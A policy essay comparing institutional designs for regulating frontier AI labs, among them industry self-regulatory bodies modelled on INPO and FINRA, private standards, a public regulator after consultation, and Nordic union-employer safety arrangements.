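### INPO and the nuclear industry's peer pressure

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, is a closer comparison for an organisation without government powers. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They expected that another bad accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each company had a reason to care about the worst operator's safety. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about INPO, is by Joseph Rees, who also studied the joint safety committees discussed by Ayres and Braithwaite.

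INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors come from other utilities, so they know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. INPO then grades the plant in confidence and has shared the grades at private meetings of the chief executives. An executive with a failing plant had to face peers who knew about it and whose own businesses it endangered.

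The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A badly run plant could therefore cost its owner more in premiums long before it had an accident.

Peer pressure didn't always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then gave the company's directors a damning assessment, and the chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure had much more effect once the regulator had shown it would close a plant.

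AI labs share some of the utilities' fear, since a disaster at one lab could bring harsh laws for all. But the utilities mostly served separate regions and lost little by teaching each other how to run a reactor. Labs compete for the same customers and engineers, and one lab may gain sales when another is embarrassed. They also have no mutual insurer that could require membership of the Authority as a condition of cover. If they did copy INPO's confidential grading, the public would not learn which lab had the worst safety record.

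### Expertise, pay, access and speed

The practical case for the industry model rests partly on salaries. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a testing staff of 100 would cost $100 million a year. Congress does not normally allow civil servants to earn nearly that much each, but an industry-funded body could pay those salaries. Thomas would also borrow engineers from the labs to help draft rules, while permanent staff enforced them.

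Insiders also know where to look. A rival's engineer may recognise at once that a lab has run a test with the model's most useful tools switched off. Thomas thinks that competition would help enforcement in another way, because each rule costs some labs more than others, and the labs with less to lose would want the body to apply it. (The same labs might, of course, push for a rule mainly because it hurts a rival.)

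Labs now decide release by release whether to let outsiders examine a model, and they can stop. A self-regulatory body could also improve access by making it a duty of membership. In Thomas's version, the body would inspect data selection, training and post-release monitoring, and would require safety evaluations even for models that a lab uses only internally. Hassabis's plan concentrates on the weeks before a public release, when a model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

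Supporters most often cite speed, since a body that can change its own tests every quarter doesn't have to wait for a federal rulemaking. But Thomas warns that a self-regulatory organisation has little reason to hurry once it exists, and that without pressure it would do best to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. He wants a federal supervisor that can request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate. This would work like the certain eight-week law in the testing example, because the labs would act in order to write the rule themselves. Without a supervisor, the Authority would lose that incentive.

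Some supporters are motivated more by distrust of the government than by trust in the companies. The president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any federal AI agency to follow White House politics. A private board would be steadier if only the board could remove its members. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. He notes that the companies already have internal safety systems to build on.

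Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same salaries, funding and freedom from slow procedures, but argues that it has never done so, whereas it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory bodies in finance, energy and horse racing.

### Private standards as a second-best solution

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make a more general argument for private standards. An ideal system would be expert, quick, cheap to enforce and accountable to voters, but these qualities conflict. Democratic procedures take time. Detailed rules give clear guidance but go out of date sooner. The people who know the technology best often have interests that differ from the public's, and those who could best represent the public tend to lack that knowledge. Since no institution can have all these qualities, Mueller and Yoo think we should compare private standards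 with the regulation we would actually get. They use the economist Harold Demsetz's term, the "nirvana" fallacy, for rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal.

Mueller and Yoo prefer voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society develop together by consensus. People close to the technology can respond to changes in it without waiting for a legislature. Several standards can compete, so everyone learns which one works, and companies can adopt the winner in many countries without a treaty. Much of the internet runs on such standards. Mueller and Yoo admit that these standards bind nobody and that industry may capture the process, but they believe good design and government support can reduce both problems.

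The internet is a favourable precedent because market pressure helps enforce its standards. Two computers that follow different standards can't exchange data, so a company that ignores the common one soon gets complaints from its customers. But an AI lab that skips a biological safety test may still have a product that works well, and may release it sooner. Market pressure is much weaker when the people who would be harmed are not the customers. Mueller and Yoo's case also depends on open participation, so it supports a broad standards organisation better than one that three competing labs design in private.

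The Appia Foundation might come closer to what they describe. OpenAI helped found it, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into open specifications that assessors can use. If a standard called for adequate protection against misuse, for example, an assessor would need to know which attacks to try and what result counts as a pass. The specifications could also let a hospital that buys an application reuse evidence about the model inside it instead of testing everything again. Appia would supply a method for checking conformity, but somebody else would still have to decide whether to act on a bad result.

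### Five questions for the designers

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, whose experience includes senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the US standards institute NIST, thought a FINRA-style body could work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they raised five questions its designers would have to settle. They wrote in July, when the White House was still considering federal supervision. The Authority's later plan makes several of those questions harder to answer.

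The question about independence comes from finance, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them before the 2008 crisis, giving the agencies an interest in keeping issuers happy. Labs that pay their own evaluators would create a similar conflict. FINRA's board has 12 public and 10 industry seats. The public majority is meant as a protection, but critics see a risk of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. If the industry governors voted together, they would need only two public governors for a majority.

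FINRA never had to deal with national security. A test of whether an AI model can design a pathogen might produce instructions that a hostile state would like to steal, while a review of a brokerage doesn't. A body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. If it brought in the intelligence agencies for protection, it could end up as an extension of them. It could instead keep dangerous tests off its premises, but then the country might first learn of a capability from an adversary.

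Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubt that the body would seem legitimate outside the industry. European and Asian allies may not want an American organisation funded by American companies to set international standards. Americans worried about jobs and privacy may not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear. Even a technically excellent Authority could have this problem, because better tests for biological risks wouldn't address concerns about surveillance.

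Their remaining questions are about what the body could inspect and measure. It would need guaranteed access to the models and people able to test them properly, most of whom now work in the private sector. The science of testing is also unsettled. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks to measure, test results often come without any estimate of uncertainty, and a certificate describes a system that the developer may change the following week. An AI body could therefore certify the wrong thing even with honest members and an independent board, whereas FINRA can at least check how much money is in a client's account.

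The Council on Foreign Relations essay recommends separate institutions for writing safety specifications, building test equipment and running evaluations. Industry could pay for the equipment but should not fund decisions about what "safe" means. The Authority, as planned, would fail this condition. Appia would also fail it if its industry founders paid for specifications that assessors then used to judge the founders' own models.

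### Can competing labs agree to slow down?

American antitrust law is hostile to agreements in which competitors limit what they sell. Agreeing on how to test models carries less legal risk, since standards organisations routinely do this sort of thing. An agreement to delay the next generation of models looks much more like a cartel, even if the companies sincerely believe those models are dangerous. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports a lawsuit accusing the four companies of making such an agreement at the expense of paying subscribers. The news broke on 21 September, three days before the Authority's name became public.

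Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial joint testing and information sharing. An essay in Lawfare suggests that Congress create a safe harbour for safety work, perhaps modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the labs already have more room to cooperate than either side implies.

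In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of competition experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. They mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. One respondent pointed to "a long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that suppressed competition.

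Another raised the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to let it defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. A slowdown among AI labs might run into the same objection, since it would plainly harm competition and its main benefit would not be to competition.

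Guidance from the agencies would only partly solve this, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Thomas wants a statute that exempts safety coordination within a supervised body. Until Congress passes one, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with antitrust protection. Either route would bring the government back into an arrangement the three labs now plan to run without it.

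### How much power Congress can delegate

Compulsory membership would also create a constitutional problem. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, examines it in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He finds a serious case for delegating authority to private experts, since the government knows less about AI than the labs do, its procedures are slow, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than a US agency. But he thinks the case is incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and its advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

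One barrier to an industry-run body is that the law limits how far the government can give private parties its power to coerce. If a lab needed a private body's certificate to release a model, the Cato Institute observes, that body's decision could put billions of dollars and years of research at risk. FINRA's rules survive legal challenges partly because the SEC must approve them. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its procedure, and in April 2026 a district court rejected a broader challenge from the brokerage Alpine Securities. An AI body would probably need the same kind of review before any serious penalty took effect, which would slow it somewhat.

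Closer supervision wouldn't satisfy the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which argues that FINRA enforces federal law through officials who weren't appointed as the Constitution requires. It says officers with real executive authority need a commission from the president, usually with the Senate's consent, and the president must be able to remove them. Thomas values a private board because the president could not remove its members. If the Foundation is right, protecting AI standards from politics in this way would also make them vulnerable in court.

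These objections don't apply to the Authority as long as labs are free to ignore it. Hoefer, who supports a FINRA for AI, thinks the constitutional test will come when Congress makes participation compulsory. He would let the private body test models and recommend action, but have a federal supervisor approve binding rules and review serious sanctions. He would also have any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, and require the body to show by then that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest labs.

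## The case for a public regulator that consults but does not bargain

Some critics of joint bargaining and of industry self-regulation would let a public authority set the safety level alone. It would first hear from labs, unions, researchers and anyone else with evidence or an interest, and it would act under a law that elected politicians had passed and could change. No lab or campaign group could block a rule by refusing to sign it. The United States already approves aircraft and new drugs in roughly this way.

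### What a fair bargain leaves out

Bargaining can fail the public even when all the negotiators behave well. Suppose, as before, that each week of testing costs a lab $10 million. The first week prevents $64 million of expected harm, the second $32 million, the third $16 million and the fourth $8 million (all figures are invented). A regulator that counted all the harm would require three weeks, because the fourth costs more than the harm it prevents.

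Now suppose the groups at the table speak for people who would suffer only a quarter of the harm. The second week is worth $8 million to them, so the lab can offer them something worth $9 million to give it up, and both sides gain. The lab can get them to give up the third week for even less. They settle on one week, and people outside the room lose $36 million of protection, though nobody has cheated or taken a bribe. A union that gave up its members' gains to protect strangers would soon face complaints from them. A regulator might also overlook the people outside the room, but a statute can order it to count them.

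Consensus also favours the side that loses least by waiting. In a standard economic model of bargaining, two sides take turns making offers, and their shares depend on how fast each loses from delay. If a month's delay takes three times as large a fraction of a public-interest group's gain as of the lab's, the lab ends up with about three quarters of whatever they are dividing. A lab that can keep selling its model during the talks will usually be the more patient side, but a lab that can't release its model until the talks finish will be the less patient one.

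Supporters of a regulator also point out that voters can remove a legislature but not a standards committee. Voters don't elect regulators either, but they do elect the legislators who set a regulator's powers and approve its budget. This gives them indirect control over the regulator, which is more than they have over a committee. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the issue about Dario Amodei, whose company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

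Governments without a suitable law can also act by stretching an old one. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare this to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. The White House order that took Anthropic's models offline in June fits their description because it relied on export controls. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency.

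### Amodei's aviation regulator

Until 2026, Amodei mostly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. He thought nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could easily miss them. In June he decided the risks had arrived. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills made it a danger to banks and infrastructure.

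Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, outside experts would test each large model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the risk that people would lose control of it, and its ability to speed up AI research in ways that worsen the other dangers. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. The testers could be civil servants or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

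Amodei would confine the blocking power to those four risks and include protections against political favouritism. He acknowledged an old objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often know too little to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He thought this had been a good reason to wait in 2023 but no longer was. He added that nuclear materials might be a better comparison than aircraft if models became dangerous enough.

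In September, Amodei (2026) called for the labs to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked every lab to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law stood in the way. Much of his proposal depended on the companies' goodwill.

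By 30 November, Amodei wanted Congress to make the main parts of his proposal compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that covers risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that a lab would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. The government could stop training and internal use as well as sales, but only through a defined administrative process, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

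The speed limit would be a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put it at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. The difference is a fair measure of how much less a leading lab will do alone than its chief executive thinks everyone should do. Amodei wants a law because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, however careful the others are.

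David Sacks, who had welcomed Hassabis's industry-run body, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that small developers, unlike large labs, can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance. The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it, and one with $500 million would spend 4 per cent.

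But Amodei's proposals are for frontier models. Anthropic's June framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). Most of the small custom models that Sacks worries about would be exempt, which answers much of his objection. But the exemption could also cover small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and safety advocates fear those too.

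Congress had passed none of this by early December. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the new Democratic majorities would try to regulate AI and that President Trump would veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### A floor that can rise but not fall

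Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has worked out in more detail how a regulator would choose a standard. Three states already require large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they test for dangers and respond to them. But a framework can be weak, and developers can rewrite their own promises. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for these frameworks and penalise labs that do not meet them.

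The scheme would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent $100 million on training in the past year. Each company's framework would have to cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, the company would say how it tests, why the test is good enough, which results would make it act and when it would tell the government.

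The regulator would draw on the labs' own practices, government analysis, independent research and its examiners' findings. ARI wants developers to contribute because they have the deepest expertise, but insists that "input is different from authorship." The regulator would set the standard itself rather than seek a compromise between the labs. If five labs spent one, one, two, two and six weeks testing for biological misuse, a committee that wrote down common practice would probably settle on two weeks. ARI's regulator could require six, because one lab has shown that it can be done, or more if the science justified it.

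Each review could raise the floor but could never reduce the public's margin of safety. A quicker test could replace a slow one if it protected people equally well. Somebody would have to judge whether it did, and much of the future argument between labs and the regulator would probably be about that judgment.

The rule could also make some labs less candid. If a lab demonstrates a stronger safeguard, that safeguard may become compulsory at the next review, with little chance of being removed later. A leading lab might welcome this because its rivals would have to catch up, but a lab struggling to compete would have a reason to keep quiet. All labs would have good reason to fight hard over the initial minimum standard. The guarantee would last only as long as the law, which would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

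ARI separates whether a lab follows its framework from whether the framework is good enough, two questions that are easy to confuse in an audit. At first, government examiners would answer both through a standing team at each lab, an arrangement modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance checking if enough competent ones existed, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks were adequate.

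ARI would rotate examiners and restrict their moves into industry jobs to keep them from growing too close to the labs. It would also have the labs pay private verifiers through a public fund.

For sudden dangers, named senior officials could order a lab to stop training a model or withdraw it from service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent. This process would be much faster than bargaining, and the lab would get a hearing before a judge but could not veto the order.

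Anthropic (2026) and ARI, in its blueprint, both say that complying with a federal regime shouldn't by itself give a lab immunity under state law. Someone the regulator failed to protect could therefore still sue the lab.

### Lessons from finance

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws a different lesson from finance than supporters of an industry-run body do. In a Roosevelt Institute essay on financial crises, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He wants to avoid locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

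The history of American stockbroking gives some support to the case for a public regulator. Private bodies, including FINRA's predecessor, began with more freedom from federal control than they have now. Their performance left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power to review and change their rules and to enforce the law directly, as the Cato Institute recounts. The model that the AI industry admires therefore took its current form partly because an earlier version with less supervision had fallen short.

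According to an essay in Lawfare, the financial system's reliance on private credit-rating agencies contributed to the 2008 crisis, and a weak AI auditor could likewise make a developer look safer than it is. The crisis is good evidence that private checks need a public authority behind them, but it gives little reason to think a public authority is enough, since public agencies supervised many of the banks that failed.

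### Staff and access

A regulator needs enough staff to enforce its rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require the government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Understaffing would therefore weaken the requirement, and a lab would benefit from anything that kept the centre short of engineers.

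The government's recent record is discouraging. A 2026 executive order made three agencies jointly responsible for a classified testing process. One of them, the cybersecurity agency CISA, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the same administration, according to the Brennan Center. Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether CAISI had the money or authority to do its job. An article in Tech Policy Press says that even rigorous evaluations by CAISI are not independent of industry influence.

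Congress could fix these problems. There are only about five frontier labs, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment at this scale might be faster than building a private auditing industry from nothing. Thomas's figure of $100 million a year for 100 good engineers is small in a federal budget. Civil service pay rules are the harder obstacle, and ARI would avoid them by using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

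A regulator has a clear advantage over a voluntary body in getting access to labs, because the law can require them to provide it. ARI would also require labs to report every quarter on how much of their research AI is doing, and within four business days of any major change. ARI thinks the government could keep enough expertise but might eventually have too few people to examine every lab in every risk area, so it leaves room for private verifiers.

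### A regulator that answers to the White House

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, and Thomas both object that a federal AI agency would follow White House politics, and more staff would not answer that objection. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the president since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, wants an office with power to block releases. Both would also answer to the president.

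According to the Cato Institute (2026), when the White House used export controls against Anthropic, the company had no warning that it might do so, and the industry had no public standard for what made a model too dangerous. ARI complains that the administration regularly stops releases on unspecified criteria. A president who can restrict companies without stated criteria can favour friendly ones, and the others will then try to win the president's favour.

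Gadinis would rather model AI standard-setting on accounting. Professional bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards in 1973, and for about 25 years it was a fairly closed group. The Securities and Exchange Commission then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board separate from the industry that paid for it, and its members became full-time and left their firms. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis wants a similar board for AI, with auditors to check that each lab follows its standards.

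The precedent is attractive, but it depends on the kind of authority he distrusts. The accountants reformed their club because a public regulator could refuse its work. Without a regulator willing to do that, an AI board might remain a club for much longer than 25 years.

Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* suggests dividing the work between private verifiers, who would measure the risks, and the government, which would keep all binding decisions. A verifier that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. The public could then see when a president ignored the measurements. Accreditation is the weak point, because a White House that disliked a verifier's results might try to have its accreditation revoked.

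ARI relies on statutory criteria and judges. These should work reasonably well against a president who wants to punish a lab, since an emergency stop needs evidence that a court will accept. They are less useful against a president who wants the labs to go faster. The safety floor couldn't fall, but an obedient regulator could decline to raise it or could ignore a lab that fell below it.

### What remains of negotiation

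A regulator that doesn't bargain still needs to learn what the labs know. In ordinary American rulemaking, the agency publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, answers the significant ones and explains its final choice. It may also appoint an advisory committee of outsiders, who can question the draft at length.

| | Public comment | Advisory committee | Voting seat in a consensus body |
|---|---|---|---|
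| Who takes part | Anyone | People the agency appoints | Parties with recognised interests |
| What they can do | Send evidence and objections | Question drafts and recommend changes | Withhold agreement |
| What happens if they still object | The agency can go ahead | The agency can go ahead | There may be no agreed text |

Suppose the regulator proposes six weeks of testing. A lab submits data showing that testing in the sixth week almost never reveals anything new, and the regulator, after confirming that the data are right, cuts the requirement to five. If the lab had said only that it could accept no more than two weeks, the regulator could have kept the requirement at six. In a body that needs consensus, the same statement might have been enough to lower the requirement.

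In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) warns that companies can use safety to keep out competitors, and wants public power, democratic oversight, and a role for workers and civil society. Many people would agree with all of that but disagree about whether workers and civil society should have a vote. This could matter a lot to a union, because without a vote it can submit an excellent comment on a draft rule and see the agency ignore most of it, with a lawsuit as its only recourse.

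Consultation also works badly in secret. Tech Policy Press points out that drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits all use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can later examine. The 2026 executive order put the most important judgments about AI inside a classified process, so public-interest groups can't see mistakes in order to correct them.

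Even an open regulator may bargain without admitting it. A lab can threaten to sue, which could delay a rule for years, or offer data that nobody else has in return for a weaker draft. The agency may reasonably decide that a weaker rule now is better than a stricter one after a long court case. This is still a negotiation, but the groups that would have had a seat in a formal one take no part in it. Publishing a record of every meeting with the labs would help. So would giving public-interest groups the right to see the regulator's evidence and go to court themselves, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

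## How Nordic employers, unions and governments set safety rules

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden let employers and unions settle more between themselves than most countries do. None of the four has a legal minimum wage, because unions and employers' associations negotiate pay. Kjellberg (2023), in *The Nordic Model of Industrial Relations*, considers this self-regulation the most important feature of the Nordic labour market. Parliaments and agencies, however, issue most of the binding safety rules after consulting both sides, and the law gives workers some powers to enforce them. The Nordic countries therefore offer evidence about both joint negotiation and regulation after consultation.

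### The right to stop dangerous work

Employees in a Norwegian workplace elect a colleague as their safety representative. The representative can stop work that puts someone's life or health in immediate danger if there is no other way to remove the danger at once. The employer can't make the representative pay for the lost production. Swedish safety representatives have a similar right.

A worker who objects to a hazard usually has to persuade the employer while the work continues, but once a representative stops the work, it stays stopped until the employer persuades either the representative or the state to let it resume.

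In 2026, safety representatives used this right against the Leonardo AW189, a helicopter that oil companies had begun using the previous autumn to fly workers to Norwegian platforms. Passengers had complained of ringing in their ears, headaches and nausea. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nye Equinor-helikoptre stanses på grunn av støy* (2026), noise measurements showed 94 to 101 decibels, compared with 90 in the older helicopters. The highest reading, 11 decibels above the older level, means about 12 times as much sound energy. Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, said that correctly worn double ear protection would prevent lasting damage.

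On 6 July the chief safety representatives at Equinor and Vår Energi stopped passenger flights in the AW189. Equinor had by then recorded 169 noise complaints, 129 of them about tinnitus. If an employer disputes a stop, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) must decide whether the danger is real. In its decision on Vår Energi, Havtil (2026) explained that a stop must be necessary to prevent deaths or serious harm to health. In a parallel letter to Equinor, Havtil (2026) mentioned seven employees on sick leave but stressed that the right to stop work applies only to acute dangers that nobody can avert in another way.

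According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Equinor får bruke bråkete helikopter* (2026), Havtil lifted the stop about a week after it began, on the condition that flying in the AW189 was voluntary and workers could take another helicopter. Per Steinar Stamnes, who leads a union branch at Equinor, said Havtil was in practice accepting that employees would get tinnitus. Another union official thought individual workers would find it hard to refuse a flight. Their objection is strong, because workers elect representatives so that nobody has to confront the employer alone.

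Engineers made the cabins much quieter over the summer, but some passengers still fell ill. In September Havtil gave both companies notice that it would order them to find the causes and reduce the risk (Paulsen and Kvamme, 2026, *Varsler pålegg til Equinor og Vår Energi etter støyutfordringer*). Stamnes welcomed the short deadline but said the union had known most of the answers before Havtil lifted the stop. In October Equinor itself grounded the helicopters after several hundred employees had reported hearing problems (Kahrs, 2026, *Equinor setter bråkete helikoptre på bakken*). Havtil's own employees had also wanted to opt out of flying in them (Fenstad, 2026, *Tilsynsansatte ville ikke fly omstridt helikopter*).

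The representatives couldn't keep the helicopters grounded by themselves, but they forced the regulator to decide within days and give its reasons in public. The right to stop work probably works best against a danger like a gas leak, which everyone can recognise as an emergency. It's much weaker when harm builds up over many flights and the experts disagree about the cause.

### Committees, sector councils and agencies

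Norwegian employers with at least 30 employees must also have a working environment committee, on which managers and workers have equal votes. The two sides take turns choosing the chair, who can break a tie. The committee can tell the employer to take a particular measure if it thinks this is necessary to protect life or health. An employer that thinks it can't comply must refer the question to government inspectors rather than simply refuse.

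Many problems are common to a whole industry, and it would be wasteful for every committee to solve them separately. In Denmark, employers' associations and unions jointly run five sector councils, which write practical guidance on tasks such as lifting patients or working on a roof. The Danish inspectorate then checks that the guidance is consistent with the law. A firm can use a different method as long as it meets the legal requirement, so the councils can be quite specific without banning a better method.

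At the national level, unions and employers mostly advise the government. Norway's Labour Inspection Authority has a council, chaired by the authority's director, in which it discusses new regulations, campaigns and working conditions with both groups. The Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion's *Tripartite Cooperation in the Labour Sector* describes the role of these organisations in labour law as advisory. In the ILO's terms this is consultation, although ministers have good reason to take the advice seriously because unions can call strikes and employers can close factories.

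### What each side gave up

These institutions rest on older bargains about who may decide what. In 1899 Danish employers locked out tens of thousands of workers for about three months. Under the September Compromise that ended the dispute, employers accepted the unions' right to organise workers and bargain for them, unions accepted the employers' right to direct the work, and both sides accepted limits on strikes and lockouts. Under Norway's Basic Agreement of 1935, employers similarly recognised the unions and their shop stewards, and the unions agreed not to take industrial action while a collective agreement was in force.

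In 1906, Swedish employers recognised workers' right to organise, and unions in return accepted the employers' right to manage. The Saltsjöbaden Agreement of 1938 added a fixed procedure for negotiations. Unions accepted restrictions on strikes and blockades that hurt third parties, and employers accepted some limits on how they could dismiss workers. Kjellberg traces the agreement partly to a threat of state regulation. Both sides preferred to write the rules themselves rather than leave them to parliament.

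When the unions accepted employers' right to manage, they also gave up most decisions about how to run dangerous machines. Workers regained some of this control through the safety laws of the 1970s, which gave their representatives legal powers that didn't depend on the employer's consent. Negotiation alone had not been enough to protect workers, even in countries with some of the world's strongest unions.

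### Binding firms that did not sign

A collective agreement can cover most of a country without any special legal device if most employers belong to an association. Kjellberg gives these figures, which date from between 2017 and 2021:

| | Employees in unions | Employees whose employer belongs to an association | Employees covered by a collective agreement | Can the state extend agreements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
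| Denmark | 63% | 68% | 82% | No |
| Finland | 59% | 69% | 89% | Yes |
| Norway | 50% | 80% | 65% | Yes, in some industries |
| Sweden | 70% | 87% | 88% | No |

Sweden relies on union pressure to reach the remaining firms. If a company refuses to sign, the union can strike, and other unions that have no dispute with the company can join in. When Tesla refused to sign an agreement for its Swedish mechanics in 2023, dockworkers stopped unloading its cars and postal workers stopped delivering its number plates. Tesla still held out for years, so a rich and determined company can resist such pressure. These conflicts are rare because most firms sign without one.

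Norway introduced a legal procedure in the 1990s for turning parts of a national collective agreement into regulation, because it expected foreign firms to bring in workers on low pay. A union or employers' association that is party to the agreement asks a public board to extend it. The board has three neutral members, including the chair, plus one from the unions and one from the employers. It needs evidence that foreign workers are getting, or may get, worse terms than the agreement provides. If it approves the request, the regulation applies to everyone doing the kind of work it covers. A Polish building firm in Oslo must then pay at least the agreed rate, even if it has never dealt with a Norwegian union, and government inspectors can check.

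The board mainly extends minimum pay in industries where few workers belong to a union, such as construction and hotels. Norwegian safety rules don't need this procedure because most of them are already law, but it could work for safety standards too. The negotiators would write the text, and a public body would decide whether outsiders have to follow it, using a test set in advance.

### How offshore oil got its forums

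Norwegian offshore oil is the closest of these cases to frontier AI. The technology is complicated, the companies know more about it than anyone else, and a mistake can kill many people at once.

When oil companies found the Ekofisk field in 1969, the Norwegian government knew little about drilling and depended on foreign firms. Its inspectors worked from checklists and approved equipment themselves. A well at Ekofisk blew out in 1977, and in 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized and killed 123 people. The investigation exposed weaknesses in the checklist approach, and from 1985 the government made each company responsible for monitoring its own compliance. The regulator focused on whether each company's monitoring system worked.

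Trust between companies and unions nearly collapsed in the late 1990s. Unions complained that cost-cutting had made the platforms more dangerous, while the companies insisted that safety had never been better. *Boxing and Dancing* (Rosness and Forseth, 2013) studied how the two sides returned to working together. A later summary, *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations* (Forseth and Rosness, 2018), argues that they recovered because they were willing to involve others, including politicians, the regulator, the press and researchers. Forseth and Rosness thought the ability to fight when safety was under pressure was as important as the ability to cooperate afterwards.

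The dispute produced two permanent bodies. One is the Safety Forum, which Havtil's *Annual Report 2025* dates to 2000. The head of Havtil chairs it, and the energy ministry attends as an observer, according to Havtil's *Tripartite collaboration explained*. Havtil's (2026) minutes of a March meeting list three employers' associations and nine workers' organisations. The forum doesn't write regulations. Its members share information and argue about the industry's main hazards.

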